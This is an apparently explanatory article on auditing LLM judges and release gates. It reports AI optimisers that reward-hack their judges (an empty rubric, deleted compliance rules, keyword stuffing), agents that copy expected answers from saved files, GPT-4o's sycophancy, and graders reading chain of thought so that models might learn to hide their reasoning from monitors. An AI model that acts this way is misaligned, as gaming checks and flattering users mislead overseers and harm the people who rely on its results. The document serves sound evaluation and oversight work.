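Hu and Tang scored these tasks against fixed answers, so the excess came from noise, which a larger test set reduces. A larger test set would not remove a judge's bias, even if its cases were fresh. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case without noise, in which a predictive model with a systematic error picks the option it rates highest, and that option is worth nothing. Holding out data for evaluation does not prevent this.

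### A release decision

The earlier section on human labels used a judge that passed 80 percent of a product's outputs, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. Suppose a new version of the product writes longer answers, and the judge passes 84 percent of them. A release gate that requires the new version's pass rate to be at least as high as the old one's would let it ship.

Before shipping, the team has people label a sample of the new version's outputs. The judge still accepts 95 percent of the good ones, but it now rejects only 50 percent of the bad ones, perhaps because the extra text makes a wrong answer look thorough. The correction formula from that section gives:

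| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Corrected pass rate | (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.77 | (0.84 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.76 |

The apparent gain of 4 points has become a fall of about 1 point. Out of 1,000 outputs, the judge passes 40 more from the new version than from the old one, with 53 more bad answers and 13 fewer good ones.

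The team has to measure the error rates on each version. If it had applied the old version's specificity of 0.70 to the new one, the corrected rate would have been 0.54/0.65, or 0.83, and the false gain would have grown from 4 points to 6.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a paper from Spotify, gives a formula that splits the measured change into its parts:

measured change = (old sensitivity + old specificity − 1) × true change + change in sensitivity × share of good outputs − change in specificity × share of bad outputs

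Both shares refer to the new version. In the example, the true change contributes 0.65 × −1.4 = −0.9 points. Sensitivity has not changed, but specificity has fallen by 20 points. Because 24.4 percent of the new outputs are bad, that drop adds 4.9 points, and the measured change is +4.0. If the judge's error rates were the same for both versions, only the first term would remain, and the measured change would have the same sign as the true change but be smaller.

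The error can also hide an improvement. In Schultzberg's example, a new version is truly 2 points better, but the judge's sensitivity is 3 points lower on the new version's outputs, so the measured change is −0.25 points. Testing more cases would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

The corrected rates still don't show that the new version is worse. With 10,000 judge verdicts and 200 human labels for each version, the 95 percent margin on the difference between the corrected rates is about 12 points. The human labels alone would give a margin of about 8 points, and narrowing that to 4 points would take about 870 labels per version. The team can conclude only that it has no good evidence of a gain.

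### Wahi's field study of prompt optimisation

An optimiser can make hundreds of such decisions without anyone looking at them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports failures from several months of running optimisers in production, across nine evaluation suites on legal and commercial documents and one on code quality. Wahi counts eleven kinds of failure, though the catalogue has twelve entries, and sorts them into four classes: judge bias, faults in the metric or the surrounding code, wrong labels, and reward hacking.

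In one failure, an optimiser was supposed to rewrite the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, so that its ratings came closer to reference scores. Instead, it replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose with no ratings, and the code that read its replies treated each one as a 3 without reporting an error. The average distance from the reference scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the gate promoted the placeholder prompt. A person found the problem later.

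A constant score can win because the metric measures only distance from the reference scores. If the reference scores are 2, 3, 3 and 4, a judge that always returns 3 is off by 0.5 on average. A judge that returns 3, 4, 4 and 5 is off by 1, even though, unlike the constant judge, it puts the four in the right order.

In another case, a program that turned human reviewers' decisions into labels marked a contract as compliant whenever a certain string was missing from the metadata. One such contract lacked legally required tax clauses. The product correctly flagged this, but the judge followed the label and marked the answer wrong. The optimiser then deleted the tax-clause rules from the product's prompt, and the product's score rose because it had stopped finding a real violation.

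In the third case, agents that could read files found saved results from earlier runs and copied the expected answers from them. On a suite of 47 contract cases, the same agent scored 100 percent with file access and 68.1 percent without it. The same thing happened on five other suites, where the true rates ranged from 35.3 to 88.9 percent.

Wahi discovered the copying through a mistake in the test set. One case had a nonsensical expected answer, which was to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No agent could pass it honestly, so a perfect score meant something was wrong. The team now plants an impossible case in each suite. This takes almost no effort, although an agent that cheated selectively could avoid detection by failing that case.

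An optimiser can also exploit the judge directly. One learned to fill the product's explanations with terms the judge looked for. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the product became no better at finding defects.

After four rounds of changes to the code-quality judge's rubric, its exact agreement with the reference scores had fallen from 46.3 to 42.6 percent. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9 percent, but that is a gain of only five out of 54 repositories in a single run.

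The study is good evidence that these failures happen, but not of how often they do. Wahi recorded problems that came up during other work and did not search for them systematically. Every agent and judge came from one model family, most suites had fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate comes from one run. The labels are also weaker than they first appear, because people scored only 15 of the 54 repositories, and a model that the team had tuned to match those people scored the other 39.

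### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

Evaluations can also mislead a team even when people check them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced negative emotions. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released.

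The problem began in training, where OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had already acknowledged that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

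The release process then missed the problem. Offline evaluations on fixed sets of test prompts generally looked good. So did the A/B test, which gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their behaviour with everyone else's. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

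*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes the selection in more detail. OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful using scores on intelligence and safety evaluations. In the A/B test, users preferred one of these, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, but OpenAI followed the metrics.

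User feedback rewarded agreeable answers in training, and the A/B test measured much the same preference, so the test could not provide an independent check. The case shows that human approval can be a biased grader too. It is not evidence that a judge model was biased, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of its offline evaluations used judge models. Some users also remained fond of GPT-4o. Fortune (2026) reported protests when OpenAI set a date in February 2026 for the model's retirement, partly because users found the newer model cold.

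Comparing each version only with the last one can hide a fault they share. OpenAI went back to its March version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was also sycophantic, as chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged at the time. A gate that rejected only versions more sycophantic than March's would have accepted any that were equally sycophantic. A fixed limit on sycophancy would not have this weakness.

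### Fixed checks that outrank the judge

A gate can let ordinary code overrule the judge on anything that code can verify. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte et al., 2026) describes a gate that an Italian IT firm uses for assistants that answer questions from a company's documents. A missing source document, a forbidden phrase or leaked personal data blocks the release whatever the judge's score, even if someone has mistakenly set that check to report problems without blocking. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (2026), on systems for detecting fraud and money laundering, puts format and policy checks before the judge.

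In Wahi's system, fixed checks run first, then a language model reviews the proposed prompt change, and finally the test suite runs again. Over about 50 rounds, this process stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of them passed the fixed checks and the reviewer, and only the repeated test run showed that they lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. The 13 include the empty rubric, which Wahi says elsewhere only a person caught, so the total may overstate what the automatic process achieved.

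Fixed checks take almost no computation to run. In one of Wahi's runs, diagnosing, writing and reviewing a change used about 15,000 tokens, the units of text that models process, while running the test suite used about 45 million. The bigger drawback is that a badly chosen check rejects good work and no judge can overrule it. One of Wahi's checks required an answer to share at least half its words with a reference passage, and it failed correct answers that left out standard wording. Two other rejections happened because the optimiser's instructions allowed three new examples per change while the check allowed only one.

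### Replies that the code cannot read

A gate fails closed if it refuses to ship a version when it can't read the judge's verdicts. Replacing an unreadable reply with an average score, as in the case of the empty rubric, does the opposite. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) counts an unreadable reply as a failure, because a false pass ships a broken agent, while a false fail only requires a retry.

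That reasoning holds only if false fails are fairly rare. In a test on 62 customer-service tasks, the improved judge wrongly passed 6 of the 52 failed attempts, and a standard judge passed 9. But each judge rejected 8 of the 10 successful attempts, and a gate with that error rate would stop most good releases.

Counting unreadable replies as failures also distorts the pass rate. In the study of Python feedback described earlier, about 9.7 percent of the judges' replies were missing or malformed. At that rate, a product with a true pass rate of 80 percent would appear to pass only 72 percent of the time. One of Wahi's prompt changes made the product return correct answers in a new format, which crashed the scoring script and could give a good version a score of zero.

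Zeloni and colleagues avoid this by recording no score and sending the case to a person. The pass rate then covers only the cases the judge scored, but if 9.7 percent of replies were malformed, people would have to review 97 of every 1,000 cases. Asking the judge again before sending a case to a person should reduce that number.

A correctly formatted reply from a judge model can still be worthless. Zeloni and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano, a cheap model, check whether 1,200 answers were supported by their source documents. Every reply was in the right format, but the model would score a random supported answer above a random unsupported one only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On the same measure, GPT-4o reached 78 percent overall, but ranged from 62 to 88 percent depending on the subject.

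### Held-out cases

A team can guard against the winner's curse by keeping some test cases away from the optimiser and using them only to check the final result. Hu and Tang scored the first and last prompts on 64 such cases. This removed the average exaggeration and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The check took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of what the optimiser used. An error of 5.7 points is still as large as many real gains, and measuring a gain of a few points would take several hundred cases.

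Small products may not have enough cases to hold some out. Wahi's largest suite used 81 cases for optimisation and held out 19. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the optimisation cases and 10.5 points on the held-out cases. Wahi considers this the study's one defensible sign of general improvement, but 10.5 points is two cases out of 19. Most other suites held out four to eight cases or none.

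Held-out cases also lose their value if the team repeatedly uses them to choose versions, because the chosen versions then fit those cases too. If the same judge scores the held-out cases, the results won't show its bias. The prompt that scored well by using terms the judge favoured would probably have done just as well on new cases. At least some held-out cases therefore need human labels.

### Margins near the threshold

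When two versions score almost the same, chance may determine which one passes. A gate can allow for this with a margin and send close results to a person. Zeloni and colleagues estimate the probability that the new version is more than 3 points worse than the old one. Their stricter setting blocks the release if that probability is at least 80 percent and sends it to human review if it is between 40 and 80 percent.

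They simulated this gate with new versions that were truly 5 points worse, unchanged or 5 points better. For comparison, they used a simple rule that ships any version scoring no more than 3 points below the old one. The figures are percentages of versions:

| True change | Test cases | Simple rule ships | Gate ships | Gate sends to review | Gate blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 20 | 41.8 | 33.0 | 47.3 | 19.7 |
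| 5 points worse | 200 | 29.3 | 22.2 | 41.6 | 36.2 |
| None | 20 | 59.7 | 51.4 | 38.3 | 10.3 |
| None | 200 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 21.1 | 2.7 |
| 5 points better | 20 | 76.7 | 71.5 | 24.4 | 4.1 |
| 5 points better | 200 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

The gate lets through fewer of the worse versions than the simple rule does, but with 200 test cases it still lets through over a fifth of them and blocks about a quarter of unchanged versions. A stricter rule would require the new version to score at least as high as the old one. Under the same assumptions and number of cases, it would let through only about 9 percent of the worse versions, but it would block about half the unchanged ones and 5 percent of the better ones.

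In prompt optimisation, a strict margin can lead to a worse final prompt. When Hu and Tang accepted only statistically significant improvements on the question-sorting task, the final prompts for the two models tested were 7.4 and 12.3 points less accurate than when the loop kept any higher-scoring prompt.

A margin allows for noise, and the simulations contained no judge bias. With 10,000 verdicts for each version, the wordier version in the release example would pass all these rules, because its observed 4-point gain is far larger than chance would explain.

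Schultzberg proposes setting the margin using past changes for which the team has both the difference in judge scores and the result of an A/B test. The team estimates how well the score difference predicts the test result. A new change ships without an A/B test only if the estimated risk that it has no benefit or does harm is at most 10 percent. In a simulated support product, this meant shipping changes that scored at least 2.94 points higher, dropping those that scored at least 3.02 points lower, and running an A/B test on the rest, which made up four out of five changes.

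The rule sets a very high threshold when scores predict little. Schultzberg tried it on 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy, with a judge that rated how informative each headline was. The ratings hardly predicted clicks, so the rule required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, which would have sent every headline to an A/B test. A team also has to run A/B tests on a random share of the changes that pass the gate, to find out whether large gains in score still lead to real ones. These tests are useful only if they measure the right outcome, as the GPT-4o case shows.

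### Human review

Human reviewers can notice faults that nobody wrote a test for, as OpenAI's testers did. However, their doubts had no formal role in the decision and could not outweigh positive numbers. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour or personality problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test results look good. It also added tests for sycophancy to its release process.

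Acting on testers' vague impressions takes time and causes some needless delays, because the impressions can be wrong. OpenAI does not report how often its testers objected to versions that turned out well. A team can check an objection by collecting outputs that illustrate it and having other people compare them with the old version's outputs, without knowing which version produced which. If they agree with the objection, the examples can become a new test.

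Reviews also have to be rare enough for people to do them properly. In simulations by Zeloni and colleagues, between 21 and 38 percent of unchanged versions were sent to a person for review. A team that makes several small changes a day would soon have more reviews than its experts could handle, and the experts might start approving changes without checking them carefully. Limiting review to high-risk changes or to close results on important cases reduces the load, but lets more unexpected faults through elsewhere.

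### Testing the gate

A gate's approval record doesn't show whether the gate works. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports 38 evaluation runs, of which the gate approved 36 and flagged 2. The two flags show that the gate can stop a version, but these counts don't show how many of the 36 approved runs had faults it missed.

A team can also test its release gate by submitting versions that it has damaged on purpose. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes this test on support-ticket software. Removing key safety rules from the prompt lowered policy compliance by 97 and 93 points on two datasets. A subtler change that biased ticket routing lowered it by 8 and 2 points. The gate blocked both versions on both datasets. To test for judge bias, a team could submit a version that writes longer answers with no better content. Each damaged version needs a full test run, and the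 gate may still miss faults that the team did not think to plant.

The correction formula gives no useful estimate when a judge finds no faults. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.25 passed every output, the corrected pass rate would be 0.25/0.20, or 125 percent. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that miss most problems in production agents, argues that a reported fault rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate without independent human data. If human labels show that the judge catches a fifth of bad outputs, and it flags none of 100 outputs, the true fault rate is unlikely to be above about 15 percent but could still be well above zero.

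## Recording versions and grades so that a grader can be audited

A grader's error rates apply only to the version the team tested. If someone has since edited the prompt, or the provider has updated the model, a correction based on the old rates may be wrong. To check this, the team needs a record of each version of the grader and a log of every grade.

### The version record

Camuffo and colleagues found that changing the prompt wording, the context or the model moved results on fairly simple labelling tasks by 12 to 85 percentage points. The record therefore has to cover everything that can change a score, including the code around the judge model.

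Here is a record for an invented grader that scores a company's customer-support replies. The record identifies each file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing a single character in the file changes the hash.

| Item | Entry | How a change could alter scores |
|---|---|---|
| Grader version | support-quality 4.0, in use since 21 September 2026 | – |
| Judge model | examplejudge-2026-08-14, a dated snapshot | Another version may be harsher or more lenient |
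| Provider and serving settings | Provider's own service, no intermediary; built-in reasoning off; replies limited to 400 tokens | An intermediary may override settings, and a low limit may cut off the score |
| Temperature | 0 | A higher temperature adds noise |
| Prompt | Hash 9f3a… | New wording may change the judge's severity |
| Rubric | Hash 41c7… | Different qualities earn points |
| Scored examples | Three, hash d08e… | The judge may copy their severity |
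| Reply-reading code | Takes the first whole number from 1 to 10; hash 77b2… | The code may misread a valid reply |
| Fallback rule | Ask again once, then record no score and send the case to a person | A substitute score may hide a failure |
| Aggregation rule | Mean of two calls; 6 or more passes | The same scores may give a different verdict |
| Validation | 18 September 2026; 200 random outputs with human labels; sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.70 | None, but corrections depend on these figures |

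Any change that could alter a score needs a new version number, even if it only fixes a typo in the prompt. The number can also show whether the grader needs to be validated again. If new code for parsing the judge's replies gives the same scores as the old code on every stored reply, version 4.0 can become 4.1 and keep its validation result. A new judge model, prompt or rubric makes it 5.0, and the team has to validate it again. If the team revalidates an unchanged grader, it keeps the version number and adds a dated line to the record.

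Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 shows why the code belongs in the record. Its changelog lists scores that Anthropic revised after improving the software that detects cheating. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the software flagged three more answers that a single agent had reached by an unintended route. Anthropic marked them wrong, and the score fell from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. For a team of agents, the software flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those questions. The agents still got eight right, so the score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24, so the score depended on the rule for handling flagged answers as well as on the detector.

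### Pinned snapshots, aliases and open weights

When a provider points an alias such as `chat-latest` to a new model, the grader's scores can change. Li tested monitoring methods on a real silent version update that had shifted a judge's scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that replacing one Qwen judge with another version made scores on the same items more lenient. An alias is a poor choice for a reward signal or a release gate, because the team can't establish later which model gave a score. It is good enough for trying out a prompt, and it saves the work of switching when the provider retires a model.

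Pinning means requesting a dated snapshot by its full name. For example, Anthropic's system card names `claude-opus-4-5-20251101` as the judge in a test of whether models help with scientific fraud. Pinning removes the most obvious source of change, but it doesn't prevent the occasional changes to the surrounding software mentioned earlier.

A service between the team and the provider can change the settings too. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), seven models checked the same items for outdated clauses. The researchers set six of them to choose the most likely next word at every step, which removes most of the randomness. The seventh, Claude Opus 4.5, ran through a proxy that set the temperature and random seed. A version record should therefore list the settings used and mark as unknown any that the team could not control.

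Providers also retire pinned snapshots, usually after announcing a date, and requests to a retired model fail. The team should add the retirement date to the version record as soon as it is announced, and compare a replacement with the old judge on the same items while the old judge still runs. After that, the team can't rerun the old judge to check a disputed score, and the stored replies are the only evidence left.

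With open weights, a team can download the model, record the file's hash and keep running that copy for as long as it has suitable hardware, and no provider can retire it. The scores can still change if the team updates the serving software or compresses the weights to save memory, and rounding differences between chips can change a borderline score. If another company hosts the model, the hash of the team's copy doesn't prove that the host runs the same file. Models that are cheap to run may also be worse judges, since small models generally showed more position bias in the tests by Norman and colleagues.

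A pinned snapshot is usually the sensible default, and open weights make sense where someone may need to reproduce a score years later. Neither guarantees identical scores, so a team still needs an anchor set.

### One log entry per grade

The version record describes how the grader should work. The log has to show what it did on each occasion, so each entry needs:

- a serial number and the time
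- the grader version and the model name that the provider returned
- the exact text sent to the judge, including the output it scored
- the judge's raw reply
- the score that the code read from the reply, and whether the reading succeeded
- any errors, repeat calls and fallbacks
- the final score or verdict
- any human override, with the person's name, the reason and the original score

Teams often keep only the final score, and then can't explain it. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, two judge models debated which of two answers was better, for up to three rounds. When the small Qwen3-1.7B debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. The saved records don't show how much of this gain came from debate, because the researchers kept the verdicts without the raw replies or any flag for replies that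 the code could not read. The code recorded an unreadable reply as a vote for answer A in the first round and kept the previous verdict in later rounds.

Suppose a judge is right in 80 percent of its readable replies, but the code can't read 40 percent of its first-round replies and records them as A. If A is the better answer half the time, first-round accuracy is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 68 percent. If every reply is readable by the last round, accuracy rises to 80 percent even though the debate has not improved the judge. The researchers could not tell how much of their gain arose this way without rerunning the experiment, so they declined to attribute it to debate.

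The debates may also have helped less than the gains suggest, because the weaker judge may have adopted the stronger one's verdicts. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 reached 89.7 percent together, and GLM-5.1 scored 90.0 percent alone.

Stored text also makes grading mistakes quicker to fix. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a judge labelled a small model's answers to trivia questions. The first run produced 190 correct answers, 10 retracted ones and no incorrect ones. The researchers knew this was wrong because they had already seen incorrect answers in the transcripts. Their code had searched each of the judge's replies for the word CORRECT, which also appears inside INCORRECT. Because they had saved the transcripts, they could regrade them in minutes, with about 1,000 judge calls per model, rather than take hours to generate new ones. A team that also saves the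 judge's raw replies can fix this kind of bug without calling the judge again.

*Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) tested judges on code comments, and some returned correctly formatted but empty replies. Others repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, or refused in a form that the parser could not read. The failure rate depended on the language and the prompt. The log should distinguish empty replies from unreadable ones, and the team should count both separately for each language it serves.

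*Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) shows how to report failures well. The researchers had groups of models revise their estimates over many turns. If a model repeatedly failed to give a valid reply, the code reused its previous estimate. On one task, the rate of these fallbacks averaged at most 3.18 percent in any included condition but reached 37.87 percent in a single trial, which the average alone would have hidden. The researchers also list the 23 of 135 trials on another task that gave no usable data. However, they used model aliases and could not verify that the versions behind them stayed the same.

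Detailed logs let a team answer questions that nobody had when the team set up the logging. For example, OpenAI was able to trace its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a single reward only because it could compare the rewards of individual answers.

### Tracing a disputed score

In the study of panels, the code for judging tasks accepted the first whole number from 1 to 100 in a reply, whatever other text surrounded it. The invented support grader has a similar rule. Suppose it passes a reply about a late parcel on 2 November and fails the identical reply a week later, and the support team objects. The log holds these two entries:

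| Log field | 2 November | 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent to the judge | Hash c5d1… | Hash c5d1… |
| Grader version | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Model name returned | examplejudge-2026-08-14 | examplejudge-2026-08-14 |
| First raw reply | "Score: 8" | "Score: 8" |
| Second raw reply | "Score: 8" | "Answers all 3 questions politely. Score: 8" |
| Scores read | 8 and 8 | 8 and 3 |
| Errors and fallbacks | None | None |
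| Final result | 8.0, pass | 5.5, fail |

An engineer can work down the table. The hashes match, so the judge received the same text both times. The grader version and model name haven't changed. The raw replies show that the judge gave an 8 each time, but on 9 November the code took the 3 from "all 3 questions". Because the code found a number, it reported no error, so a count of failed readings would not have revealed the problem.

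The engineer corrects the code to take the number after "Score:" and runs it on all the stored replies. If this changes the scores of 240 of the 40,000 replies and turns 90 fails into passes, the team adds corrected grades for these cases as new entries that refer to the old ones. Because some scores changed, the grader becomes version 5.0. The team can calculate the sensitivity and specificity of version 5.0 from the stored replies to the 200 labelled outputs, without new labels or judge calls.

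If the judge really had given a 3, the next step would be to send it the same text several more times. Scores scattered between 3 and 8 would suggest noise. If the judge now gave a 3 nearly every time, something behind the same model name would probably have changed.

### Storage, privacy and protection against alteration

Keeping the full text takes little storage. At 20 kilobytes per entry, 10,000 grades a day take up 200 megabytes, or 73 gigabytes a year. Privacy is the harder problem, because the text may include customers' names, addresses and complaints, and the log then becomes a second store of personal data.

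If names don't matter to the grade, it is better to remove them before the text reaches the judge than to remove them only from the log, because the log then holds the exact text that the judge read. The team can also store the text separately from the rest of the log entry, limit who can open it and delete it after a set period. After deletion, the score, version and hash remain, but nobody can check the judgment against the text. A plain hash doesn't fully protect short texts, because someone could hash every possible phone number and look for a match, so the team should compute the hash with a secret key.

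The grader should be able to add entries to the log but not edit or delete them. A team can also include the previous entry's hash in each new entry, so that anyone who edits an old entry has to recompute every later hash to hide the change. A person with full control of the log could do that, so the team should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as an auditor. These measures protect entries from later changes but don't show that they were accurate when written.

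### Graders that read the chain of thought

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that some of their graders had received the model's chain of thought when they should not have. Developers read this reasoning, which the model writes before it answers, for signs that the model intends to cheat or cause harm. If a grader also receives it and lowers the reward for alarming passages, the model may learn to leave them out while behaving the same way, which would make the reasoning less useful as a warning.

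Anthropic disclosed a first error in its February system card for Opus 4.6. The reward had taken the reasoning into account in fewer than 0.01 percent of training episodes, mostly late in training. All of these episodes involved simulated users asking for long reports on topics related to misuse.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for the model Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed a much larger error. In about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes, the code that computes rewards could see the chain of thought. The error affected three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't explain in its account how it noticed the error. It thinks the error plausibly affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep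 secrets, but doesn't know by how much. According to readers' comments on a later post about the incidents, the problem also affected Opus 4.7, in 7.8 percent of episodes, and Opus 4.8 to a much smaller extent.

One of those readers argued that the exposure should have done no harm, because the model's reasoning should not affect a grader that checks whether an office task is complete. Others replied that such graders often apply broader standards of behaviour too. Anthropic's report partly supports the second view, since the code that received the reasoning included preference models, which score how good a response is overall.

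OpenAI found its own case when it built a system to detect this kind of exposure automatically and ran it on past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5 percent of the training trajectories, which are complete records of the model's attempts at a task. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reviewed OpenAI's report on the incident in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, after OpenAI gave it an early draft.

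OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had a substantial effect, and gave three kinds of evidence:

- The affected graders gave similar rewards with and without access to the reasoning.
- A measure of how well people or other models can monitor the reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.4 Instant again without the error and found no difference on this measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
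- OpenAI deliberately graded reasoning in several experiments, and the properties it examined did not change. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model.

Redwood mostly agreed, and its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern the news had raised. The remaining concern is about effects too rare to show up in averages. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1 percent of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowered the reward only there, the penalty would reach 15 trajectories in every million, since 1.5 percent of all trajectories were affected. The average reward would hardly move, but the model could still learn to stop mentioning the wish. Redwood estimated a chance of perhaps 3 percent that the training had suppressed something of this kind.

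OpenAI's comparison of rewards could not rule this out. Its benchmark was how often graders with slightly different prompts disagreed. If they already disagree 3 percent of the time, an extra 1 percent due to the reasoning would be hard to detect. A tiny effect can still matter if training is long enough, but OpenAI treats the amount of training as a commercial secret. Redwood guessed that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens, in which case 1 percent of 1.5 percent would be 1.5 billion tokens.

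Redwood also thinks other influences on the reasoning may matter more than these accidents. OpenAI trains some models on the outputs of earlier ones, which can pass on the earlier models' habits. Rewards for the final answer can also change how a model reasons.

### Checking what a grader reads

Errors like these can survive a careful review of the version record, because the record describes the input that the team intended. Someone has to look at the text that the grader received. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests reading 100 random samples of it. How well this works depends on how common the error is:

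| Share of inputs affected | Chance that 100 random inputs include one | Inputs needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 percent | Over 99.9 percent | 36 |
| 1.5 percent | 78 percent | 199 |
| 0.01 percent | 1 percent | About 30,000 |

A person reading 100 inputs would almost certainly have seen the larger Anthropic error, but would have had little chance of finding the smaller one. The reader also has to know that the reasoning shouldn't be there. A team can improve the odds by sampling separately from each kind of task and from the last part of training, where the smaller error was concentrated.

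Redwood's second suggestion, which works at a larger scale, is to change only the chain of thought in a random set of trajectories and check whether the reward changes by more than it does when the grader scores the same trajectory twice. The controlled tests for length or formatting use the same method. It can miss a grader that receives the reasoning but only occasionally changes its score because of it, like the one in Redwood's scenario. A simpler check for that case is to put a unique string in the reasoning and search for it in everything the grader receives. A match proves that the grader was exposed to the reasoning, even if the score didn't change. One reader of the post pointed out that software teams routinely run automatic tests of this kind before releases.

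Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error would have taken a few person-hours, and that a fairly reliable process for preventing it would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These figures are rough, since Redwood describes its account of what happened inside Anthropic as speculation, but they still seem low next to the cost of a training run.

Monitoring the model's behaviour is not a substitute for recording versions and grades, because it looks for bad behaviour by the model, and a model may behave well even when its grader reads more than it should. Monitoring also misses some bad behaviour. Anthropic checks its training tasks in advance for exploitable rewards and monitors the training itself. In a test with realistic examples of reward hacking, a key part of this monitoring reliably caught about 90 percent. One example it missed was a wrong answer stated so confidently that the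 grader model accepted it.

### Who should audit, and with what access

The engineers who run a grader can check its inputs and error counts every week, but they may miss a fault caused by their own assumptions. A second team should repeat some of the checks. It needs the version records, the code and the full log, and it should draw its own sample. For a small company with a low-risk product, a colleague who reads 100 random log entries a month may be enough.

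Outside auditors matter when other people have to rely on the results, but auditors without access can be badly wrong. In its post about Anthropic, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping the chain of thought from its graders. OpenAI's scan later showed that it had not fully done so.

Reviewers who work only from a company's documents also depend on the company to disclose what matters. In its first draft, Redwood complained that OpenAI had left out crucial information, and OpenAI then added answers to the most important questions. Redwood still found OpenAI's report convincing only for readers who trust OpenAI to some degree, and not for those who suspect it of choosing its evidence selectively.

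METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has had somewhat more access. For METR's March 2026 review of a risk report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic shared five passages removed from the public version and a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. That helps with checking an argument, but an auditor of a grader would also need to read the inputs and run tests like those above. In its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR similarly argued that ordinary pre-release tests can't establish whether a model is just learning to evade the monitors, because finding out takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

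Companies have good reasons to protect trade secrets and users' data. An auditor can accommodate this by working on the company's computers and taking no copies. METR considers it reasonable for a developer to check a report for confidential details before publication, and had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI's review was for that purpose. But the company shouldn't be able to remove a finding because it is unwelcome. Writing this limit into the contract, along with the auditor's right to choose the samples, would help.

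### Logging under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Whether these rules apply to a grader depends on what it grades.

A grader that marks students' exams is likely to be a high-risk system itself, because the Act lists evaluating learning outcomes as a high-risk use. The list also includes evaluating workers' performance. A grader that only scores a chatbot's replies during development is not on the list, so the logging duty does not apply to it directly. But if the product it tests is high-risk, the provider's technical documentation must describe the testing and include test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must keep that documentation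 for ten years, which is longer than most hosted judge models are likely to remain available.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as exam marking, so a team should check which date is in force. For most systems, the logging duty requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. It does not list items such as raw replies or fallbacks, so a company could probably comply and still be unable to explain a disputed grade.

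## Replacing one judge version with another

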